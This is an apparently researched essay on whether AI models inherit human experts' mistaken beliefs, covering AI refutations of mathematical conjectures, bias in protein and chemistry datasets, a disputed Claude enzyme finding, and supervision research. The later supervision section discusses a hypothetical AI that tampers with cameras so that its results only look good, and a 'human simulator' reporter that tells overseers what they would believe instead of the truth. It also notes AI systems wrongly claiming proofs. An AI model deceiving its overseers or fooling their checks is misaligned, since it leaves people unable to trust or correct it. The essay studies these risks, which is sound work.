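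Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, showed in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) how unlikely a blind search would be to find such a map. A polynomial of degree d in three variables has C(d + 3, 3) coefficients. If all three coordinates have degree 7, their derivatives have degree 6 and the determinant can have degree 18. Every coefficient of the determinant except the constant must be zero, which gives C(21, 3) − 1 = 1,329 conditions (Tao's post gives 1,299, apparently a slip). Each coordinate has only C(10, 3) = 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 in all. The coordinates of the actual map have degrees 7, 6 and 4, which still leaves 679 conditions on 239 coefficients.

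Such counts don't rule out a solution with special structure, and Tao describes one. A cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic in three ways, because any of the factors can be the linear one. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if the two polynomials in a pair share no root, their roots stay separate under small changes, so multiplication is reversible near that pair. Alpöge's map is essentially this multiplication, restricted to a three-dimensional slice that happens to be equivalent to ordinary space. Tao had no fully satisfying explanation for that equivalence.

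*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) derives essentially the same map with elementary algebra. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, started from the polynomial x + x²y, made the simplest available choice at each step and solved for the remaining coefficients. He writes that he had at first thought it "too much to hope for" that this polynomial could be part of a three-dimensional counterexample. Like Wood's claim, his derivation suggests that people had the necessary tools. But he already knew the counterexample, and a former student had pointed out a useful feature of it.

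The Jacobian result is a weaker example of a shared human error than the unit distance result, because opinion on the conjecture was less settled. Harvard University's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* quotes a 2015 book that says the conjecture was widely believed in two dimensions but suspected to be false in higher ones. The two-dimensional case remains open. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that Claude, when asked what mathematicians had believed, said they were divided. Claude also denied that anyone had found a counterexample, presumably because its training data predated the discovery.

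### Hardness assumptions that failed

Computer scientists often can't prove that a problem is hard, so they assume that a few well-studied problems are hard and show what would follow. One of these problems, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Another is to find the shortest path between every pair of points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for shortest paths. Researchers had tried for decades to lower these exponents, and many came to assume that nobody could.

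*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model found the underlying algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on the hardness of a related problem, and it instead found a fast way to solve that problem. It produced 16 million tokens without human input. The task was based on the common belief, so this run is unusually clear evidence that a model need not act on a belief in the human text it was trained on.

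The belief and the means of refuting it both came from the literature on reductions, which are methods for turning one problem into another. If 3SUM reduces to problem B, then a fast algorithm for B also solves 3SUM quickly. Researchers used this to argue that B must be hard, since they believed 3SUM was, but it also allows a search for a fast 3SUM algorithm to focus on B. Here, B amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers and reading only some entries of the result. The model adapted a method from 1982 to skip work that contributes only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other multiplication formulas and failed.

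As with unit distances, experiments could not have exposed the error. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n², and the algorithm's hidden constants are enormous. But the difference matters for a theory built on the exact exponents. Fischer (2026) notes in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that a large body of results about which problems are hard has lost its foundation.

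Within weeks, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM that needs no matrix multiplication. The algorithm modifies known methods, and the whole solution takes about five pages. This too suggests that people had not been looking where an answer was within reach. The assumptions had never been proved, though, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams say that researchers made them to be tested.

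### What refutations and confirmations show

In November 2026, AI systems proved two famous statements that most experts expected to be true. One is the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes a statement of "full confidence" that it is correct. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It means that certain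 formulas that are easy to write down cannot be calculated efficiently.

| Statement | What most experts expected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | True | False |
| Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | Divided | False |
| 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses | True | False |
| Riemann hypothesis | True | True |
| VP ≠ VNP | True | True |

Only refutations give direct evidence of whether a model inherited the experts' blind spots. A model that had absorbed every expert belief would try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof would not show whether it was following the experts. In a refutation, only the humans are wrong. The model must have abandoned their belief, or not acted on it, for long enough to disprove it.

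Counterexamples may be easier for AI systems to find than proofs, so the refutations do not show that experts are usually wrong about conjectures. When Gowers first heard of the unit distance result, he mistook it for a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering if mathematicians were finished. He was relieved to learn it was a disproof, since he could imagine a machine reaching a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Andrew Blumberg, discussing the Jacobian result in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), values a counterexample less than a proof because it teaches mathematicians less.

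That distinction is now somewhat weaker. In Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, Kevin Buzzard said in July that AI could not yet create a delicate proof of 150 pages. The November proofs went well beyond this. In the same article, Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, complained that AI supplies the "how" without the "why". According to the dates in Gao (2026), *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, a mathematician explained the Jacobian counterexample geometrically within four days, but the Riemann proof came with no paper to explain it.

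A larger problem is that failures rarely become public. Daniel Litt notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from giving models whole lists of problems, of which they solve some. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many problems were in its collection. After checking the proof, the company measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing. This measurement is useful in the same way as pass@k, but it covers only one problem, which OpenAI chose because a model had already solved it. Wood warns that the published result leaves out all the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof, and that it may be easier for a model to convince people than to be correct.

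Leaving out failures can make inherited beliefs especially hard to detect. Suppose a company gives a model 500 conjectures that experts believe, of which 50 are false. For 45 of the false ones, the model shares the experts' belief, looks only for a proof and finds none. It searches for counterexamples to the other five and finds two. It also proves 20 of the true conjectures. If the company reports only these 22 successes, readers will see two overturned beliefs and no sign that the model followed the experts on 90% of the false conjectures. A failed search for a proof looks the same whether the conjecture is false or just difficult. The bail records have a similar gap for defendants whom every judge jailed.

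Like Move 37, the refutations show that a system can escape a shared belief, but not how often it does.

### Systems with less human data

Matrix multiplication provides a comparison with systems that learned less from people, which could help. The ordinary method multiplies two 2 × 2 tables of numbers with eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven, and applying it twice multiplies two 4 × 4 tables with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

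In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the search for such methods as a single-player game in which each move uses one multiplication and the player tries to finish in as few moves as possible. It was based on AlphaZero and started without any known multiplication methods. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4 × 5 table times a 5 × 5 table from 80 to 76.

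AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, draws on human data through a language model that proposes changes to computer programs. Another program scores the results, and the best candidates become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best, Strassen's 49, had stood for 56 years.

Both systems therefore beat human records, one without human examples and the other using a language model trained on many of them. The comparison is far from a paired test, because the systems differ in almost every other way and their 4 × 4 results hold in different kinds of arithmetic. Mathematicians also had not generally concluded that 49 was the minimum, so beating that record did not correct a shared error.

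AlphaProof lies between the two because it began with human proofs and then learned from a proof checker. During training it looked for disproofs as well as proofs, so the checker could reward it for disproving a false statement, which should weaken any habit of assuming that a given statement is true. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the organizers already knew the answers, so the contest could not reveal an error that experts share.

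Learning without human data also has a drawback in problems like these, because the human text that contained the mistaken belief also supplied the means of correcting it. A system like AlphaTensor might find a better multiplication formula, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest computer search as a way to improve on the one they use. But to refute the 3SUM hypothesis with such a formula, a system would also need the reductions that connect the two, which people had spent decades building. The unit distance proof likewise depends on class field towers from the human literature.

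### A second model on the same route

A single success could be luck, so it would help to see another model reach the same idea independently. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt at this in *Stellar Colosseum*. Their system runs many copies of a language model that propose strategies, criticize one another's proposals and combine the ones that survive. After the unit distance result was public, they gave the problem to the system, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution, based on towers of number fields.

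Lin and colleagues call this an independent rediscovery. A model without internet access can still reproduce an answer from its training data. If Gemini's training data ended before 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced the result, the model cannot have learned the proof from public text. If the data ran later, even a news report mentioning algebraic number theory would have given it a large hint. The draft uses slightly different tools, called relative unit groups, which makes word-for-word copying less likely, but the idea could still have come from the training data.

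The researchers could also have passed on information unintentionally. They chose a problem they knew had a counterexample, and they knew which approach worked. If they asked for a construction, or let the system run until it reached number fields, the result would be less independent than it looks. The draft is also weaker evidence than a checked proof, because Lin and colleagues say only that it was "pursuing" the improved bound.

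If the rediscovery is genuine, models from two companies escaped the same human belief, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The rediscovery would not show that the method reliably avoids shared errors. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among many candidate answers can hide a mistake they all contain, and that a rare but promising idea may disappear when the system merges proposals. Another system they describe, Momus, addresses part of this problem by asking fresh copies of the model to prove both the conjecture on which a proof has stalled and its negation.

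A tester could use a similar arrangement to measure inherited belief directly, with conjectures that mathematicians proved or refuted only after a model's training data ended. The tester would run the model many times on each conjecture, without revealing the answer, and count how often it looks seriously for a counterexample. Half of the prompts would add that experts believe the statement. If the model rarely tries to refute the false conjectures under either wording, it has probably absorbed the common belief. If it tries less often only when the prompt mentions experts, it is deferring to the opinion stated in the prompt. Publishing every run, including the failures, would also show the total number of attempts, which the announcements of 2026 omit.

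## Protein design: separating nature's limits from researchers' habits

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and that shape largely determines what it can do, such as speed up a reaction or attach to a virus. A protein designer chooses a sequence that is meant to fold and do a given job. Living things mostly use 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, while protein databases hold billions. Researchers can test a design by making the protein in a laboratory and measuring what it does, but they can't prove mathematically that it will work.

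Most design models learn from a sample of natural proteins shaped by both evolution and researchers' choices. Evolution produced only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and natural selection kept those that helped organisms survive. Researchers then chose which organisms to sequence, which proteins to crystallize and which results to report. A model learns the effects of both, but only the researchers' choices can contain a human blind spot.

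A kind of protein may be missing from the databases because it doesn't work, because evolution never tried it, or because nobody has looked in the right organism. A model trained on the databases will tend to rate it as unlikely in all three cases. Sequencing neglected organisms can reveal proteins that researchers had missed, and making a missing protein in a laboratory can show whether it works.

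### What researchers chose to record

Public protein databases grew without any plan for sampling the diversity of life (Arcadia Science, 2024), yet many models treat them as if they reflected the natural distribution of proteins. The review *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* (2025) reports that the databases overrepresent standard laboratory organisms, proteins related to humans and to disease, and families that are easy to test. These are often sensible priorities, but they become a blind spot when people or models treat the proteins researchers have studied most as the ones most likely to work.

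The known structures are also biased because researchers found most of them by growing crystals, which some proteins rarely form. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that polyethylene glycol, an additive that helps proteins crystallize, appears in only 36% of the entries in the Protein Data Bank, the main archive of protein structures, although its success rate is 59% and many proteins crystallize only with it. The gap between these percentages doesn't show the size of the error, because they measure different things. But if crystallographers tried the additive too rarely, some proteins are missing from the archive because of a laboratory habit.

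This kind of bias can spoil a calculation that is correct on paper. *A probabilistic view of protein stability, conformational specificity, and design* (2023) describes BayesDesign, a method that looks for sequences likely to fold into a chosen structure. By Bayes' rule,

p(structure | sequence) ∝ p(sequence | structure) / p(sequence)

for a fixed structure. BayesDesign takes the top term from a model trained on crystal structures and the bottom term from a model trained on a much broader collection of sequences. Suppose that sequences of some type are four times as common among crystallized proteins as in the broader collection. The ratio for those sequences could then come out about four times too high, even if they fold no better than others. The paper suggests that this mismatch is why BayesDesign's proteins were no more stable than those from the crystal-trained model alone.

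### How sampling becomes a preference

A protein language model learns to predict amino acids from the rest of a sequence, much as an ordinary language model predicts words. Its likelihood for a whole protein shows how typical that protein looks. One common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | context))

Here L is the length of the protein and p(sᵢ | context) is the probability the model gives to the amino acid found at position i. Lower perplexity means a more typical protein. Designers often use likelihood as a stand-in for fitness (how well a protein works) because the two tend to rise together in experiments.

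In *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, Ding and Steinhardt (2024) found that these models systematically assign higher likelihoods to proteins from some species, whatever the protein. They trace this largely to how often each species appears in popular databases. According to Valence Labs' summary of the study, species explained between 26% and 69% of the variation in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for protein type.

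Suppose, for example, that a database has 900 versions of an enzyme from bacteria that live at moderate temperatures and 100 from bacteria that live in hot springs. At ten positions, the two groups use different amino acids. A model that matched these proportions would give the moderate version a probability of 0.9 at each position and the hot-spring version 0.1. If it treated the positions separately, it would rate the moderate enzyme 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely, even if each enzyme works perfectly in its own surroundings. A real model would do better because it can use the rest of the sequence as a clue to the kind of organism. If the database had equal numbers of each version, the preference would disappear.

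If a designer started from the hot-spring enzyme and kept every change that raised its likelihood, the changes would replace its unusual amino acids with common ones, and the enzyme could lose its tolerance of heat. Valence Labs says the special adaptations of organisms that live in extreme conditions are particularly at risk, but thinks the bias may matter less for proteins meant for humans, mice or the bacterium *E. coli*, which the databases cover well.

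Protein models have a similar problem with viral proteins. *Beyond Nativeness* (2026) found that a widely used family of models internally arranges sequences along a main line, with well-modeled proteins from cells at one end, shuffled and random sequences at the other, and viral proteins in between. Viral proteins work, so a low likelihood can reflect scarce training data rather than poor function. Larger models shortened the line, but by different amounts for different virus families. The models did keep information that distinguishes viral proteins from others, which a designer might recover by using more than the likelihood.

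Filtering by likelihood can also bring the bias back after a designer has escaped it. Suppose a program generates 1,000 designs, of which 900 resemble common proteins and 100 don't. If 10% of the familiar designs work and 20% of the unusual ones do, testing the 100 unusual designs would produce about 20 successes. A filter that keeps the 100 designs with the highest likelihood would probably select only familiar ones, and about 10 would work. The laboratory would then have no results for the unusual designs, much as court records don't show how defendants whom every judge jailed would have behaved if released.

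Designers can't drop their filters, because most sequences don't work and laboratory tests are expensive. The review lists several partial remedies, such as giving rarely sampled sequences more weight in training, adding DNA collected directly from soil or seawater, and scoring designs by structure and energy as well as likelihood. Structure scores also have weaknesses. *A probabilistic view of protein stability* mentions designs that a structure model predicted with high confidence would fold, but that turned out to be insoluble. The model was wrong about sequences unlike its training data, so some designs that look like escapes from known proteins result from the model's errors.

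### A measured habit, from chemistry

The clearest measurement of how researchers' habits affect a trained model comes from chemistry. Jia and colleagues studied crystals that form when metal oxides react in hot water with amines, a large class of nitrogen-containing molecules. A public database held 5,010 such structures made with 415 amines, but 70 of the amines (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures.

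To check whether popular amines work better, the researchers tested 55 amines: 27 popular, 16 unpopular and 12 that weren't in the database. Major suppliers sold all of them, and prices did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers planned ten reactions for each amine, choosing the acidity and the quantity of amine at random, and carried out 548 in total. At least one reaction produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the other 28 (75%). A difference that large would often arise by chance, so the experiment doesn't show that unpopular amines are better, but it doesn't support the chemists' preference either.

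The team found a second habit in its own laboratory notebooks. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions of one type, almost all at pH 8, the value in the first published recipe. The random reactions succeeded over a wide pH range, and more often at higher pH.

Jia and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a reaction would succeed. One training set came from the notebooks, including failures, and the other from the random reactions. Both sets covered the same 37 amines. They tried the same standard algorithms on each set, kept the best, and tested the resulting models on 110 new reactions with 11 other amines.

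| Measure | Trained on chemists' choices | Trained on random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| Successful reactions that the model predicted | 46% | 85% |
| Amines with a correctly predicted success, out of 7 possible | 5 | 7 |

Only 41 of the 110 test reactions succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time. The model trained on chemists' choices did little better. The two models disagreed on 23 reactions. The one trained on chemists' choices predicted failure for all 23, while the other predicted success and was right on 16. If both models had been equally good on such reactions, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 9% of the time, so this test alone is only suggestive.

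The test also favored the model trained on random reactions, because the test reactions had random conditions too. In a less one-sided follow-up, the researchers ran 100 more reactions that only one of the two models predicted would succeed. For two amines, both models had predictions to test, and the model trained on chemists' choices was right on 16 of 20, compared with 12 of 20 for the other. For six more amines, only the model trained on random reactions predicted successes that the other didn't, and at least one of its suggestions worked for each amine. Training on chemists' usual choices seems to have produced a model that was reliable near familiar recipes but predicted too few successes elsewhere.

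This experiment is close to a pair of training runs that differ only in whether the data reflects human habits. However, the random reactions still relied on human knowledge, because the researchers drew the conditions from a range centered on the published recipe, after ruling out physically unreasonable ones. Randomness removed the chemists' preferences only within that range. The experiment also doesn't show how strong the same effect is in protein design, where the number of possibilities is far larger and a random sequence hardly ever works.

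### Routes to a new protein

Protein designers can rely on known proteins to very different degrees. In 2003, Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington designed Top7, a 93-amino-acid protein with a fold not seen before in nature. Their program alternated between choosing a sequence to fit the shape and adjusting the shape to fit the sequence, lowering the molecule's estimated energy each time. The real protein's backbone differed from the design by about 1.2 ångströms on average, less than the length of a carbon-carbon bond.

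The program that designed Top7 relied on known protein structures as well as physics, although people call this approach physics-based. It built its starting shapes from short fragments of those structures, and its energy formula used statistics from them. In this respect, the program resembles AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games but had a good deal built in. Top7 has a new fold and is very stable, but later experiments found that it folds less smoothly than most natural proteins of its size.

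Generative models rely more directly on known proteins, because they learn from large collections of structures or sequences and then produce new ones. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (2026) examines how well Claude can design minibinders for several targets. Minibinders are small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Designing one used to take specialists months per target. Models that propose proteins and rank which are most likely to bind have sped this up, but experts usually still need days or weeks to run them. The usual measure of success is the hit rate, the share of tested designs that bind. If some targets are much easier than others, the overall hit rate depends heavily on which ones a tester picks. For example, five targets at 60% and ten at zero would average 20%.

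AAP's *Basecamp Research brings EDEN's antibiotic and vaccine design models to Claude Science* (2026) reports that 97% of the antibiotic peptides (short protein chains) designed by a model called EDEN were active in the laboratory against bacteria that the World Health Organization considers priorities. Basecamp Research's chief executive, Glen Gowers, attributes this to EDEN having learned from billions of years of microbes making antibiotics and evolving resistance to them. On that account, EDEN succeeded by using nature's record well, and its hit rate doesn't measure how far it went beyond that record.

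A designer can also update a model with laboratory measurements. The model proposes some variants of a protein, the laboratory measures them, and the model learns from the results before proposing more. One common rule picks the variants s with the highest

score(s) = μ(s) + κσ(s)

where μ(s) is the predicted performance, σ(s) is the model's uncertainty and κ sets how much it explores. Suppose a familiar variant has a prediction of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while an unusual one has 0.5 and 0.3. With κ at 0, the laboratory would test the familiar variant. With κ at 1, the scores are 0.65 and 0.80, so it would test the unusual one. If the prediction was too low because of biased training data, the measurement can correct it.

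In 2025, a group that included Frances Arnold used this approach on five positions in an enzyme, which allow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations. In three rounds of experiments, they raised the yield of a desired product from 12% to 93%. The enzyme didn't evolve to carry out this reaction, so the result went beyond what natural selection had favored. But the protein could change at only those five positions, and measurements can correct the model's predictions only within the region that people choose to search.

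### Distance from nature and a fair test

Designers often use sequence identity to report how close a design is to known proteins. This is the percentage of amino acids that match when they align the design with its closest known relative. Proteins with quite different sequences can fold into the same overall shape, so designers who claim novelty should also compare shapes.

Distance from known natural proteins is no achievement by itself, because it's easy to get. Shuffling the amino acids of a natural protein will probably produce a sequence far from everything in the databases, but it will almost certainly not fold. A design is better than natural proteins only if it does the same job better under the same conditions. Even then, it may differ from a natural protein by only one amino acid, which would hardly make it new.

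A hit rate therefore needs a baseline. For EDEN's peptides, the most informative control would be shuffled versions with the same amino acids reordered, since many short, positively charged peptides damage bacteria whatever their sequence. If 5% of the shuffled peptides were active, nearly all of the 97% hit rate would be due to the order the model chose, but if 80% were active, the model would have added much less. Testing a natural peptide alongside the designs would show whether they were also stronger than what evolution had produced.

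To find out whether a likelihood filter helps, the laboratory would also test a random sample of the designs it rejected. Everyone would have to use the same targets, number of attempts and threshold for success, fixed before the tests. The designers would also have to publish the failures. Joshua Schrier, who worked on the amine study, told Chemistry World that including failed experiments is essential for models that predict well, though the literature usually leaves them out.

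Such tests could help a designer separate nature's limits from researchers' habits. Suppose a model rejects a group of unusual designs, half of which turn out to work. The designer could retrain the model, giving each species equal weight. If it now accepts the working designs, the earlier rejections were probably due to what researchers had chosen to sequence. If it still rejects them, evolution may never have produced anything similar, or the model itself may be flawed.

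### The disputed CRISPR-like system

Databases of natural DNA also contain things that nobody has noticed. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues note in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (2026) that software usually searches these databases for features people have specified in advance, so it misses anything odd that isn't on the list. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, wanted to know whether Claude would notice such oddities, so they had it examine reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

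About 950 Claude agents worked for some 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they gathered more than 200,000 of the enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One was a reverse transcriptase from viruses that infect bacteria, with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside it. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system adapted for gene editing. Anthropic announced on September 23, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

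Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. The team had not published this, but it had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that Claude was not trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists cannot access them. Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberate copying, but finds it more plausible that the search drew on more human direction and earlier knowledge than the word "autonomous" implies.

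Some of that human contribution is undisputed. Anthropic's researchers chose the family of enzymes, and earlier studies had already identified this one. Another bioengineer, Seth Shipman, said that many in the field know about these systems. Biologists had learned from the history of CRISPR that odd repeats beside a gene deserve attention, and any model trained on their papers would have learned this too. According to the technical report, the first phase had no human intervention and ended with the written reports. In the second, the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

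Yoon and colleagues have evidence that Claude noticed the repeats in the data. The session transcripts show Claude looking directly at the DNA, and the researchers linked its recognition of the pattern to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it unlikely that Claude just recited something it had read. Earlier text could still have given it a hint, because someone who had heard about the repeats would also see them when they looked.

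The match with Mestre's work is weak evidence of copying too. Two groups that study the same viruses can find the same pattern because it is there. A shared mistake or arbitrary detail would be stronger evidence, such as one of Claude's reports using "jumbotrons", the Copenhagen team's private nickname for the enzymes. Outsiders can't look for such overlaps while Mestre's drafts remain unpublished, and they can't inspect Claude's training data.

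Even if Claude worked independently, we would learn little about human blind spots from the finding. If Mestre is right, at least one team had already seen the repeats. If nobody had, biologists had overlooked a pattern, which is different from holding a mistaken belief about it. Nor has anyone shown that the system is useful. In late October its function was still unknown, and Yoon and colleagues had not shown that the enzyme is active. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports a common objection, that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often easy and the real discovery is working out what it does.

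A test with invented data could show whether Claude needs any hint. Researchers could copy the database, insert 20 artificial systems with unusual features that no one has described, and run the same search. If the agents flagged 18, their own inspection of the DNA would be enough to explain the September finding. If they flagged two, prior knowledge or human guidance would look more important. The artificial systems would need features quite unlike CRISPR's, or the test would only show that Claude had learned from biologists what to look for.

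## Supervising a model when its judges share its errors

Biologists could check Claude's CRISPR-like repeats by looking at the DNA. For a legal argument or a business plan, the only check may be the opinion of a person or another model. A human judge can approve a mistake because people generally make it too, or reject an answer because it is better than the one people would give. Approving a shared mistake is harder to notice because the model and the judge agree, so nobody has a reason to look further.

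Suppose a model's answers differ from human judgment on 1,000 questions, and are better on 100 and worse on 900. A reviewer who approves 50% of the better answers and 5% of the worse ones will approve 50 better answers and 45 worse ones. Only 53% of the approvals are right, because worse answers outnumber better ones nine to one. The reviewer also rejects half of the better answers.

Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates must also approve each answer. If the two make mistakes independently, they approve 25 better answers and about two worse ones, so 92% of the approvals are right, but three quarters of the improvements are lost. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share of correct approvals stays at 53%. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer half of the time and judges independently otherwise, the share rises only to 61%.

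This calculation leaves out the mistakes that the model shares with people, because the two agree on those questions. Suppose they agree on another 9,000 questions and are both wrong on 300 of them. A review of the 1,000 disagreements would miss those 300, and reviewers who did look at them would probably approve all the model's answers.

### Reporting the truth or reporting what people believe

A model may contain the information needed to correct a human mistake and still repeat it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Sometimes the video would look good only because someone had tampered with the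 camera. To predict that video accurately, the system must account in its calculations for tampering that a person watching the video can't see.

The developers could add a "reporter", a component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple cases where people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the video.

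Both reporters answer the simple cases correctly, so those cases don't distinguish them. If people mislabel some of the cases, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces the wrong labels while the translator is penalized for giving the true answers. Suppose people mislabel 2% of the cases and each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99%. The usual loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a reporter gives to the labeled answer. The translator's loss is then about 0.10 and the simulator's is 0.01.

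The vault is a thought experiment. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible counterexample. They also find it plausible that a reporter trained on simple cases would keep translating in hard ones, since the system already understands the vault. They consider adding more cameras, which is much like adding more reviewers, but worry that a sufficiently capable system could find plans that fool every camera.

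### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Researchers can test how much a capable model copies from a poor supervisor by letting a small model take the supervisor's place. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

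PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model with correct labels 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered about a quarter of the gap when the smallest model supervised it, and often more than half with better supervisors. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. That task is the closest to real supervision, since developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

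The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell as the student began to fit the wrong labels. On the language tasks, stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires correct labels. Students also tended to agree with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. A student that was always right would agree with a 60% accurate supervisor on 60% of questions, so any agreement above that must include shared mistakes.

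Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The remedy works only if the student's answers are better than its supervisor's. Here they usually were, because the student had learned from text by people far more competent than the small model. Burns and colleagues say this may have made their test easier than supervising a superhuman model. They also note that their students may not have learned how small models err, whereas a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people do. When the mistake is a human blind spot, both the student's training text and its human supervisor are likely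 to have it, and making the student more confident would strengthen the error.

Later work by Goel and colleagues supports this concern. They trained 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 language tasks and found that students improved less when their mistakes were already similar to their supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels would have got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. It was also right on 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor could answer, so it had learned from the supervisor as well as relying on what it already knew. Neither source of improvement is available when both models are wrong in the same way.

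### Which mistakes get through

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations for why students don't copy all of their supervisors' errors: the student can represent more than its supervisor, its training limits how closely it fits the labels, or training stops before it has learned the errors.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out an exact answer for a simple class of students called linear learners. In the main case,

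student's squared error = A + ‖Pe‖²

A is the squared error the student would make even with correct labels, e is the supervisor's error, and Pe is the part of e that the student can represent. The student filters out the rest of e, so its squared error is A plus the squared size of Pe. Suppose A is 1 and the supervisor's squared error is 5, with 4 from one kind of mistake and 1 from another. The student's squared error is 2 if it can represent only the smaller mistake, but 5 if it can represent only the larger one, which is no better than the supervisor's.

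A language model trained on human text can represent common human mistakes very well, so this kind of filtering would probably remove few of them. Large networks may behave differently from linear learners, but the formula shows why a more capable student isn't necessarily safer.

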